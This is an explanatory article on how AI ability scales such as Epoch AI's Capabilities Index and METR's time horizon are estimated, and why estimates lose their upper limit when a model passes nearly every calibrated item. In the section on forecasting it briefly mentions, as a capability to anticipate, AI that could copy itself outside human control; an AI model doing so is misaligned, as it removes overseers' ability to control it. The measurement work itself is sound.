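# Extending AI ability scales above the hardest calibrated benchmark items

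## How models and test items are placed on one scale

An ability scale for AI places models and test items on the same number line, models by how capable they are and items by how hard they are. An item is one scored task or question, such as a programming job with an automatic checker. On some scales, a whole benchmark (a published set of tasks with a common scoring rule) counts as a single item. The positions come from records of which models passed which items. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. The research organisations Epoch AI and METR have adapted it to AI. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, publishes the time horizon.

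### Why forecasters do not project pass rates

The simplest record of progress is the share of a test's items that a model passes, but it is a poor basis for a forecast because it cannot exceed 100%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, scores published by Epoch AI in 2025 show OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 at 1%, its o1 of December 2024 at 73% and its GPT-5 of August 2025 at 87% (o1 and GPT-5 both at a medium reasoning setting). A straight line through the o1 and GPT-5 scores reaches 100% in March 2026 and predicts impossible scores after that. A forecaster can instead use a curve that levels off below 100%, but then the forecast is that a slightly better model and a vastly better one will both pass nearly every item.

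Tests have the same defect at the bottom of their range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Simply switching to a harder test when models approach the top score on the old one does not help, because the two sets of scores have no common unit. GPT-5, for example, scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 25% on FrontierMath. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a main reason for building a new measure, since models reach the top of benchmarks faster and faster, and without a way to compare benchmarks, nobody can say how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ahead of GPT-2.

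A measure that can keep rising as models improve matters most for forecasting dangerous capabilities. Kwa and colleagues give the examples of AI that could develop biological or nuclear weapons on its own, or copy itself outside human control, and they note that many developers have committed to using measured capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. To prepare safeguards in time, a developer has to estimate when models will reach a level that none has reached yet, so the measure has to extend beyond the level of current models.

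Such a quantity also helps people judge whether one model was a large advance. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one ability number for this purpose, and judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a major advance in building exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into an attack. Measuring the pace of progress also requires such a quantity, because a pass rate already close to 100% cannot show that progress has doubled in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research at that company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), one of its central conclusions is that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before.

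### The item response formula

Item response theory, the standard toolkit of psychometrics (the measurement of mental abilities by tests), starts from a single encounter between one test-taker and one item. It gives the chance of a pass as

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the AI model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a model passes it half the time. The slope a, which psychometricians call discrimination, sets how fast the chance of a pass rises as ability moves past the difficulty.

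For an item with a slope of 1, the chances work out like this:

| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | Chance of a pass |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each row is two units of ability above the one before. The first two steps each add 38 percentage points and the last adds only 10. A further step to 6 would add less than 2. With a slope of 2, the probability of a correct answer on the same item would rise from 2% to 98% between abilities of −2 and +2. With a slope of 0.5, it would rise only from 27% to 73%. A steep item therefore sharply separates models near its difficulty but hardly separates those far from it.

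The formula can also be inverted to convert a pass rate into the distance between a model's ability and an item's difficulty. The odds of a pass are the number of passes per failure, P/(1 − P), and their natural logarithm equals a(θ − b). A model with an 88% pass rate passes about 7 times for each failure, and one with a 98.2% pass rate passes about 55 times. As the pass rate approaches 100%, the odds and their logarithm grow without limit.

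### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Model abilities and item difficulties are all unknown at the start, so they have to be estimated together from passes and failures alone. The grid below shows how, using invented data. Each cell gives the share of a model's many attempts at an item that passed, and a dash means the model never took the item. The example sets every slope to 1.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
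|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | – | – | – |
| Model B | 73% | 50% | 27% | – | – |
| Model C | – | – | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Model D | – | – | 88% | 73% | 27% |

If item 1 has a difficulty of 0 and model A passes it half the time, A's ability is also 0. A passes item 2 on 27% of attempts, a log-odds of −1, so item 2 is one unit above A's ability, at a difficulty of 1. Model B passes item 1 on 73% of attempts, a log-odds of +1, so B's ability is 1. B passes item 2 half the time, which is consistent with both being at 1. B passes item 3 on 27% of attempts, so item 3 has a difficulty of 2.

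Item 3 links models A and B to models C and D, which were not given items 1 and 2. C passes item 3 on 73% of attempts, which places C at 3, and D passes it on 88%, which places D at 4. C's results place item 4 at 3 and item 5 at 5, and D's results give the same two values. The grid places models A and D four units apart even though they have no item in common. C took harder items than B, so plain averages would rank C lower (45% of attempts passed, against 50% for B), although C is two units more able.

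Real results never agree this neatly, so software searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to the recorded scores overall. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, starting every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusting them all together by least squares. Their 1,324 scores filled only about a fifth of the grid. Empty cells matter little as long as shared items connect every part of the grid. Without B's result on item 3, the invented grid would split into two unconnected parts, and no calculation could recover the distance between them on the scale.

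This method assumes that one number per model is enough. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but chose a single number for simplicity. They tested how well it works by comparing predicted with actual scores. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for) was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, but several fell short on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The single number is therefore a decent summary, but it hides some specialisation. Epoch AI also computes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, it had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity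 because the general collection contained almost none on the subject.

### The free zero point and unit

Placing item 1 at 0 was an arbitrary choice. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave each difference θ − b, and therefore every predicted pass rate, unchanged. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying all abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing all slopes by 10 would give the same predictions. The data determine only the relative sizes of the differences.

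Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit, usually by fixing the values of a few models or items, which serve as anchors. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the same work, they score 130 and 150. GPT-5's score is 46% higher on the first scale and 15% higher on the second, but neither percentage measures how much more capable it is, because both depend on the choice of zero point. Ratios between gaps stay the same whatever zero point and unit are chosen, so it is meaningful to say that one model's lead over its predecessor was twice another's.

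The size of the gaps between models on an ability scale depends on the formula used to build it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. Under the logistic formula, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing a given item by the same factor, so equal gaps have an exact meaning. But the modeller chose that curve, and forecasters project the spacing between models, which another rising curve could change while keeping the models in the same order. Epoch AI calls its scale linear but adds that other things people care about need not change linearly with it.

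### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale with no maximum, applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks. The expected score on a benchmark replaces the chance of a pass, so a benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model should score 50%. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's questions range in difficulty, with a wider range giving a shallower slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from an expected 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a value.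 Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together using Bayesian methods, which yield a range of plausible values for each model, and reports the average with a 90% interval.

METR's time horizon uses individual tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their difficulty by how long they take people. Skilled professionals attempt a task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes its human time, t. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. For each AI model, Kwa and colleagues then fit the curve P(pass) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t))). This is the item response formula with log t as the difficulty and log h as the ability, except that the slope β belongs to the model instead of the item. The value h is the time horizon, the human time of tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. In the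 original study it ran from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, nearly twelve doublings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not measure how long a model can work unattended, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even near the 50% horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

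METR's scale uses human completion time, a unit that lay readers can picture, but it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, and that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models by estimating each task's difficulty largely from the models' results and comparing it with human time. The assumption held well over most of the range. Between 2 and 30 minutes, however, difficulty barely rose with human time, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The ECI doesn't need this assumption and can include almost any benchmark with a score between 0 and 1, but readers can interpret an ECI of 150 only if they know which models score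 near it. *BRIDGE* (2026) combines the two approaches by estimating difficulties from model results and then calibrating them to human completion times.

In practice the scales have moved together. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. At the ECI's launch, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. This agreement was observed in models that failed a fair share of the items they were tested on.

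If a model E in the invented grid passed all five items on practically every attempt, its ability would have to be well above 5, the difficulty of the hardest item. But few test records could show how far above, because an ability of 10 predicts a pass rate of 99.3% on that item and an ability of 20 predicts almost exactly 100%. METR encountered a real case in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. What does an ability number mean for a model above every calibrated item, meaning every item whose difficulty has been established from earlier results?

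## Why the estimate loses its upper limit when a model passes almost everything

When a model's ability exceeds the difficulty of every calibrated item, its ability estimate is mainly a lower limit. Passes rule out low abilities, but ruling out high ones takes failures, and such a model has few or none.

### What a perfect record does to the fit

To estimate a model's ability θ, software computes how probable the model's record of passes and failures would be at different values of θ. That probability is the likelihood, and the θ with the highest likelihood is the maximum-likelihood estimate. If the attempts are independent, the likelihood is the product of one probability per item, which is the chance of a pass if the model passed the item and the chance of a failure if it failed.

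The items in the invented grid had difficulties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Suppose model E attempts each of them once and passes all five. The likelihood is then the product of five chances of a pass:

| Candidate ability of model E | Likelihood of five passes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 7 | 86% |
| 10 | 99.2% |
| 20 | 99.99996% |

Every factor rises with θ, so their product also rises and never reaches a peak. A higher ability therefore always fits the record slightly better, and the best-fitting ability is infinite. The record does set a lower limit of about 3.2, because an ability below that would produce five passes less than one time in twenty.

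Calculus gives the same answer. When every slope is 1, the logarithm of the likelihood changes with θ at a rate equal to the number of passes observed minus the number the formula predicts. This rate is zero at the peak, so the best-fitting ability is the one at which the two numbers are equal. No finite ability makes them equal for a model that passes all five items, because the formula always predicts fewer than five passes. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) gives the general rule that, without an added constraint, there is no estimate for a test-taker who passes or fails everything, or for an item that everyone passes or fails. Software that reports a finite ability for a perfect record has therefore used something besides the record, such as a prior (an assumption, made before seeing the scores, about which abilities are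 plausible) or clipping, which replaces a score of 100% with a slightly lower one.

A single failure makes the estimate finite. If model E fails item 5 and passes the other four, its estimated ability is about 4.3, where the predicted number of passes equals four. The upper limit depends entirely on that one failure, so it disappears if the failure turns out to come from a broken automatic checker. With equal slopes, it doesn't matter which item E failed, because only the number of passes enters the equation. Failing item 1, the easiest, would also give 4.3.

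### Item information and the standard error

An item narrows the ability estimate most when its outcome is hardest to predict. Psychometricians measure this with the item's information, a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's slope and p is the model's chance of passing. For an item with a slope of 1, information peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 at 95% and 0.0099 at 99%. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) uses this formula to pick the most informative next question for each test-taker. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is one over the square root of the total.

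If a model passes half the items on a 100-item test, all with the same difficulty and a slope of 1, the test provides 100 × 0.25 = 25 units of information about its ability, so the standard error is 1/√25, or 0.20. At a 95% pass rate, the information drops to 4.75 and the standard error rises to 0.46. At 99%, the information is 0.99 and the standard error is 1.0, five times what it was at 50%. Reducing it to 0.20 again would take about 2,500 items that the model passes 99% of the time.

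Steep items lose information fastest as a model's ability rises above their difficulty. An item with a slope of 2 carries four times as much information as an equally difficult item with a slope of 1 when the model's ability matches that difficulty, but less than a tenth as much when the model is four units above it. A shallow benchmark such as WeirdML therefore still helps separate very strong models when a steep one of equal difficulty, such as ARC-AGI, barely does.

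The example also treats 100 items as 100 independent pieces of evidence, but repeated runs of the same item provide less evidence than the same number of independent items. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI model ran the same task repeatedly, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. Their baseline model predicts about 60% if runs are independent. METR launches six runs per task, giving more than a thousand results for each AI model, but repeating a task does little to make up for a lack of harder ones.

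### Why the long side of the interval points upward

A standard error is symmetrical: it puts the same distance above the estimate as below it. Near 100% this is misleading. Exact intervals, computed from the probability of each possible number of passes, look like this for the 100-item test, with ability measured from the items' common difficulty:

| Items passed | Best estimate | Standard error | Exact 95% interval |
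|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 95 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| 99 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 to 8.3 |
| 100 | infinite | none | 3.3 to no limit |

With 99 passes, the interval extends 1.7 units below the estimate and 3.7 above it. The upper side is longer because a single failure is stronger evidence against abilities well below the estimate than against abilities well above it. A model 2 units above the items would fail about 12 of the 100, so a record with one failure practically excludes that ability. A model 7 units above the items would fail only about one item in 1,100, but it would still have about a 9% chance of failing at least one of the 100.

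### Converting one benchmark score into an ECI value

The same reasoning applies to a whole benchmark on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark measures ability well only within a certain range. Actual scores scatter around the fitted curve, and dividing this scatter by the curve's steepness converts it into an error in ECI points. For Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, a calculation with Epoch AI's public code puts a model that scores 50% at an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and one that scores 95% at 176 ± 4.

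These figures imply a slope of about 0.2. One more ECI point raises the expected score by about 5 percentage points in the middle of the curve, but by only about 1 at 95%. A scatter of about 4 percentage points therefore corresponds to less than one ECI point in the middle and about four near the top.

The ±4 is probably too large, because the calculation assumes that scores scatter equally at every level. Real scores scatter less near 0% and 100%, so the method works best in the middle range. Epoch AI's statistical model for the index makes the scatter proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which would make the uncertainty about ±1.7 at 95%, and about ±3.8 around an ECI of 184 at 99%. The choice of noise model considerably changes the size of the interval, but under either model the interval grows without limit as the score approaches 100%.

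### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping. It samples task families, tasks and attempts at random from the real ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then refits the curve, and repeats this many times. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. If a model fails only a few long tasks, some samples will omit most of those failures and give a very long horizon.

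In a January note on the limitations of the time horizon, METR (2026) estimated that the error is usually about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models. The table shows how the error changes on the 228-task suite that METR introduced the same month. This suite gives GPT-5 a longer horizon than the earlier one did. The first three rows predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

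| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 1.9 | 3.4 |

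The lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate for every model, while the upper limit rises far above it for the last two. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, likewise attributes the Opus 4.6 interval to the model solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Opus 4.6 was clearly better than its predecessors, but the data were not enough to determine how much better, or whether progress had sped up.

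Mythos Preview's figures come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which cites a report in The Decoder. METR put the result at the top of the range that its existing suite could measure. Only five tasks in that suite take people 16 hours or more, and a model that passed three of five such tasks could have a true pass rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Mythos Preview has a higher estimate and a higher lower limit than Opus 4.6, but its upper limit is 11 hours lower. This can be expected when a handful of tasks determines the top of both intervals, so it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 might be the stronger model.

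METR measured Opus 4.5 on two task suites, which provides a direct test of this explanation. The newer suite has 228 tasks, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). With more hard tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, as the information formula predicts, while the estimate itself rose by only 11%.

All of these limits, upper and lower, are calculated as if the human times were exact. METR had successfully timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that including the uncertainty in human times widens the intervals by 14%, which is modest compared with how far the upper limits stretch. A systematic error in the human times would have a larger effect. If it were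 as large as the typical difference between people, it would shift the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

### Signs that a model has left the calibrated range

To check whether a published ability number still has a meaningful upper limit, a reader can start by counting the items with pass rates between 10% and 90%. An item at either end of that range carries 36% of the maximum information for its slope, and the information falls quickly beyond it. Epoch AI applies a similar rule, giving a model an ECI value only if at least four of its normalized benchmark scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A model with scores above 90% on all but three benchmarks would get no value, while a model that qualifies keeps its scores outside the range too. The rule is only a minimum, since four scores of 89% would satisfy it even though all of them are close to the ceiling.

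On METR's scale, the count works better for groups of tasks with similar human times than for single tasks, because repeated runs of one task often agree. Opus 4.6 passes about 98% of the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. If all tasks had the same slope, those 82 would give as much information about its ability as six or seven tasks that it passes half the time. The total of 228 tasks is therefore a poor guide to how precisely the scale measures the most capable models.

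An estimate above the hardest calibrated item depends on the shape of the fitted curve in a region with no data, but estimates become unreliable well below that level. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, yet since 8 May 2026, when it added Mythos Preview, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Tasks become scarce at roughly 16 hours. The update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds tasks with far longer estimated human times.

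It also helps to refit the curve without one task or a small group of tasks. In the 100-item example, one extra failure lowers the estimate by 0.04 for a model with 50 passes and by 0.7 for a model with 99. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning research tasks on which it had done far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

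In the same note, METR changed the record of Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weaker model would fail enough long tasks to determine the right-hand side of the curve. Opus 4.6 failed too few, and it was the only model whose horizon fell substantially under this change. The drop shows that its estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5.

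None of these checks catches faulty items, which can create a false upper limit. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark, contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Suppose 6 items in the 100-item test have wrong answer keys. A model of unlimited ability would pass 94, and the exact interval would place it between 1.9 and 3.8 units above the items' difficulty. That interval looks normal, but its upper limit comes entirely from the six wrong keys. The remedy is to read each failed item, which is quick when there are so few.

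## Estimating and reporting ability near a perfect score

Until harder tests exist, any number for the ability of a model with a perfect score depends partly on a choice that the test results don't determine. The analyst can report just a lower limit, assume in advance which abilities are plausible, penalise extreme estimates, or alter the score slightly. These options give very different numbers for the same results.

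Suppose a model attempts 20 independent items, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and passes them all. Its best-fitting ability is infinite, as it is for model E.

### The lower limit

The 95% lower limit is the ability at which a perfect record would have a 5% chance. If the chance of passing each item is P, the chance of passing all 20 is P²⁰. This equals 5% when P is 86.1%, which is 1.82 in log-odds. A quick approximation without logarithms is that a model that passes all n items has a failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 20 items this gives 15%, close to the exact 13.9%.

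Adding items of the same difficulty raises the limit slowly. Passing all of 200 items gives a limit of 4.19, and passing all of 2,000 gives 6.50. Passing all of 20 items with a difficulty of 3 would give 4.82, which is higher than the limit from the 200 easier items.

The lower limit needs no assumption about which abilities are plausible, but it does depend on the items. If the 20 items were five groups of four near-copies, and the model passed or failed each group as a whole, there would be only five independent passes and the limit would drop to 0.20. If the items were independent but had slopes of 2 instead of 1, the limit would drop to 0.91, because on steeper items ability doesn't have to exceed difficulty by as much to make a pass nearly certain. The passes also have to be genuine, since a model that had memorised the answers would get the same lower limit as one that had solved the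 problems.

### Priors, penalties and clipping

A forecaster usually wants a single best value as well, and a prior can provide one. Bayesian methods multiply the likelihood by the prior to get the posterior, the distribution of plausible abilities after the results are in. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the most probable ability is the one at which

20(1 − P) = θ/s²

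The left side is the number of failures the formula predicts, and the right side is the pull of the prior towards 0. With s = 1, the two sides are equal at θ = 2.13, where the formula predicts about two failures, although the model had none. With s = 3, they are equal at θ = 3.83, where it predicts 0.4. Both estimates use the same 20 results, so the difference of 1.70 comes from the prior alone.

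The 90% intervals differ even more, running from about 1.3 to 3.2 under the narrow prior and from 2.3 to 7.4 under the wide one. The narrow prior's interval extends below the lower limit of 1.82 because that prior gives abilities above 2 a probability of only 1 in 40. Moving the narrow prior's centre from 0 to 4 would raise the most probable ability to 4.27.

An analyst can estimate the centre and spread of the prior from other models in the data, but that works badly for the newest and strongest model. The other models are mostly older and weaker, so the prior pulls the new model's estimate down towards theirs. Letting the centre rise with release date would fix this but introduce circularity, since any trend a forecaster then fitted to the estimates would partly reflect the trend in the prior.

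A flat prior, which treats all abilities within some range as equally plausible, is the worst option for a perfect record because the estimate depends heavily on where the range arbitrarily ends. If the range runs from −50 to 50, the posterior is almost level from about 6 upwards, and its mean is 26.8. Doubling the range to ±100 moves the mean to 51.8. In both cases, the mean is roughly midway between the lowest ability that the data don't rule out and the top of the range.

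Ridge regularisation is equivalent to a normal prior. It subtracts a penalty, λθ², from the log-likelihood, so an extreme ability is chosen only if it fits the data much better than a moderate one. A λ of 1/2 gives an ability estimate of 2.13, the same as the normal prior with standard deviation 1, and a λ of 1/18 gives 3.83. Some common statistical software applies a ridge penalty by default, so an analyst can adopt a prior without noticing.

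The psychometrician Thomas Warm proposed a less arbitrary correction in 1989. Maximum-likelihood estimates tend to lie too far from the difficulty of the items, and Warm's weighted likelihood offsets this by multiplying the likelihood by the square root of the test's information. Information shrinks as ability moves past the items, so the weighted likelihood peaks at a finite ability. When all items are alike, this is equivalent to adding half a pass and half a failure to the record. The 20 passes then give odds of 20.5 to 0.5, or 41 to 1, and an estimate of ln 41 = 3.71. This method doesn't require choosing a spread, but the estimate is finite only because of the added half-failure, which was not observed.

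Clipping replaces a perfect score with a value just below 100%, so the analyst's choice of that value determines the ability estimate. Replacing 100% with 99% gives log-odds of 4.60, replacing it with 99.9% gives 6.91, and every further 9 adds another 2.3. Clipping also ignores the length of the test, since a perfect score on 20 items and one on 2,000 give the same value. When a model passes every item on a test of about 3,000, the 95% lower limit on its log-odds is already 6.91, the same value that clipping at 99.9% gives as the estimate.

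| Method | What it adds to the 20 passes | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% lower limit | only a confidence level | at least 1.82 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | abilities above 2 are rare | 2.13 |
| Warm's weighted likelihood | half a pass and half a failure | 3.71 |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 3 | abilities above 6 are rare | 3.83 |
| Clipping to 99% | a 1% failure rate | 4.60 |
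| Clipping to 99.9% | a 0.1% failure rate | 6.91 |
| Flat prior from −50 to 50 (mean) | abilities up to 50 are equally plausible | 26.8 |

Bootstrapping doesn't reveal the uncertainty in a perfect score. Every resample of 20 passes is also 20 passes, so an analyst who clips the pass rate to 99.9% gets a logit of 6.91 every time and an interval of zero width, even though the data place no upper limit on ability.

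### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, with Emilia Álvarez, 2026) gives two reasons: the uncertainty estimates are better justified, and readers can compare models directly.

Separate intervals are awkward for comparing models because they don't show how likely it is that one model is stronger than another. Before the change, Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an overlapping interval from 142.6 to 147.3. A Bayesian fit produces thousands of complete sets of plausible abilities, difficulties and slopes, and the share of those sets in which Gemini is ahead of o1 estimates the probability that Gemini is stronger.

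The new model's likelihood uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. For each AI model and benchmark, the item response formula gives the distribution's mean, and a noise parameter estimated separately for each benchmark sets how widely scores vary around it. A beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to between 0.001 and 0.999.

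Epoch AI's prior for ability is flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale, which is later converted to ECI points. Benchmark difficulties have the same range and must sum to zero, and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. Epoch AI makes no assumption about how ability relates to release date, developer or computing power, which avoids the circularity described above. Its 90% credible intervals run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of each model's posterior.

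A flat prior of this width gave an absurd answer in the 20-item example, but the ECI is less vulnerable to this problem. It requires a model to have four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, and because these are not near the floor or ceiling, they provide most of the constraint on the model's estimated ability. The prior is also very wide on the ECI scale. If typical slopes lie between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, one raw unit equals 5 to 12 ECI points, so the prior allows abilities at least 250 points above the average benchmark difficulty. For a benchmark on which the model scored 100%, the clipping rule therefore matters far more than the prior.

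### Why the clipping value matters

Suppose a model scores 100% on one benchmark with a slope of 1 and a noise parameter of 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's prior for noise, and the analyst clips the score. The table shows the best-fitting ability relative to the benchmark's difficulty, first when the analyst converts the clipped score to log-odds and then under the beta likelihood.

| Score after clipping | Simple conversion | Beta likelihood |
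|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 4.9 |

The beta likelihood reduces the effect of clipping but does not eliminate it. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 per ECI point, similar to the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best fit is about 18 points above the benchmark's difficulty with a clip at 99% and about 25 points above it with a clip at 99.99%. At the rate observed when the ECI was launched, this rise of between 6 and 7 points corresponds to more than a doubling of METR's time horizon. The shift would be larger on a less noisy benchmark, but the model's other scores would reduce it.

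Clipping a perfect score to 99.9% also puts an upper limit on the ability estimate, which the original score could not do. As ability rises, the beta distribution concentrates more of its probability between 99.9% and 100%, leaving less at 99.9% itself. For a model 10 units above the benchmark's difficulty, the likelihood of a score of exactly 99.9% is only about a hundredth of its maximum. The clipped score therefore counts as evidence against a very high ability, even though the model made no mistakes.

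Soon after the change, Tim H (2026) reported in a LessWrong post, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that the choice of clipping value affects the published index. It can also affect models without perfect scores, because Epoch AI fits all the parameters together. A different clip can change a benchmark's slope and difficulty, which changes the estimated abilities of other models tested on it. It can also shift the raw values of the two models that fix the scale, which would stretch or shrink every other gap between models.

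It would be better to treat a perfect score as a censored observation, recorded as "99.9% or higher", and use the probability of that whole range. The likelihood would then keep rising with ability, as it does for a perfect record on individual items, and any upper limit would have to come from benchmarks the model had not mastered or, visibly, from the prior. If the number of questions is known, an analyst could instead use the counts of passes and failures. Clipping turns every perfect score into 99.9%, but a perfect score on a 30-question test is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, while a perfect score on a 1,000-question test is compatible with a rate of only up to 0.3%.

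### METR's regularisation mistake

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, although the AI models it measures do fail some tasks. Its formula has two unknowns for each model, the horizon h and the slope β. Until 3 March 2026, the software fitted them by maximising ten times the log-likelihood minus β², rather than the likelihood alone. The β² term is a ridge penalty on the slope, and it pulled every curve towards a flat line, on which task length would not affect the chance of success.

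The penalty distorted strong and weak models in opposite directions. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so the data fix the upper part of its curve, and a curve that descends too gently from there reaches 50% at too long a task. A weak model fails most tasks, so the data fix the lower part, and a curve that is too shallow reaches 50% at too short a task. The 80% horizon fell for practically every model, because it depends on the slope directly:

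80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1 (using natural logarithms) and a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

METR corrected the mistake by making the penalty so small that it has no practical effect. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The original penalty visibly changed the results for models near the top of the suite, although the data would have outweighed it for a mid-range model.

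### Stray failures on easy tasks

Removing the penalty did not steepen the shallow curves enough, because stray failures on easy tasks also flatten them. The less probable a failure was, the more it lowers the log-likelihood. A failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance of success lowers it by 0.7, and one on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance lowers it by 6.9. The software can make such a reduction smaller only by flattening the whole curve.

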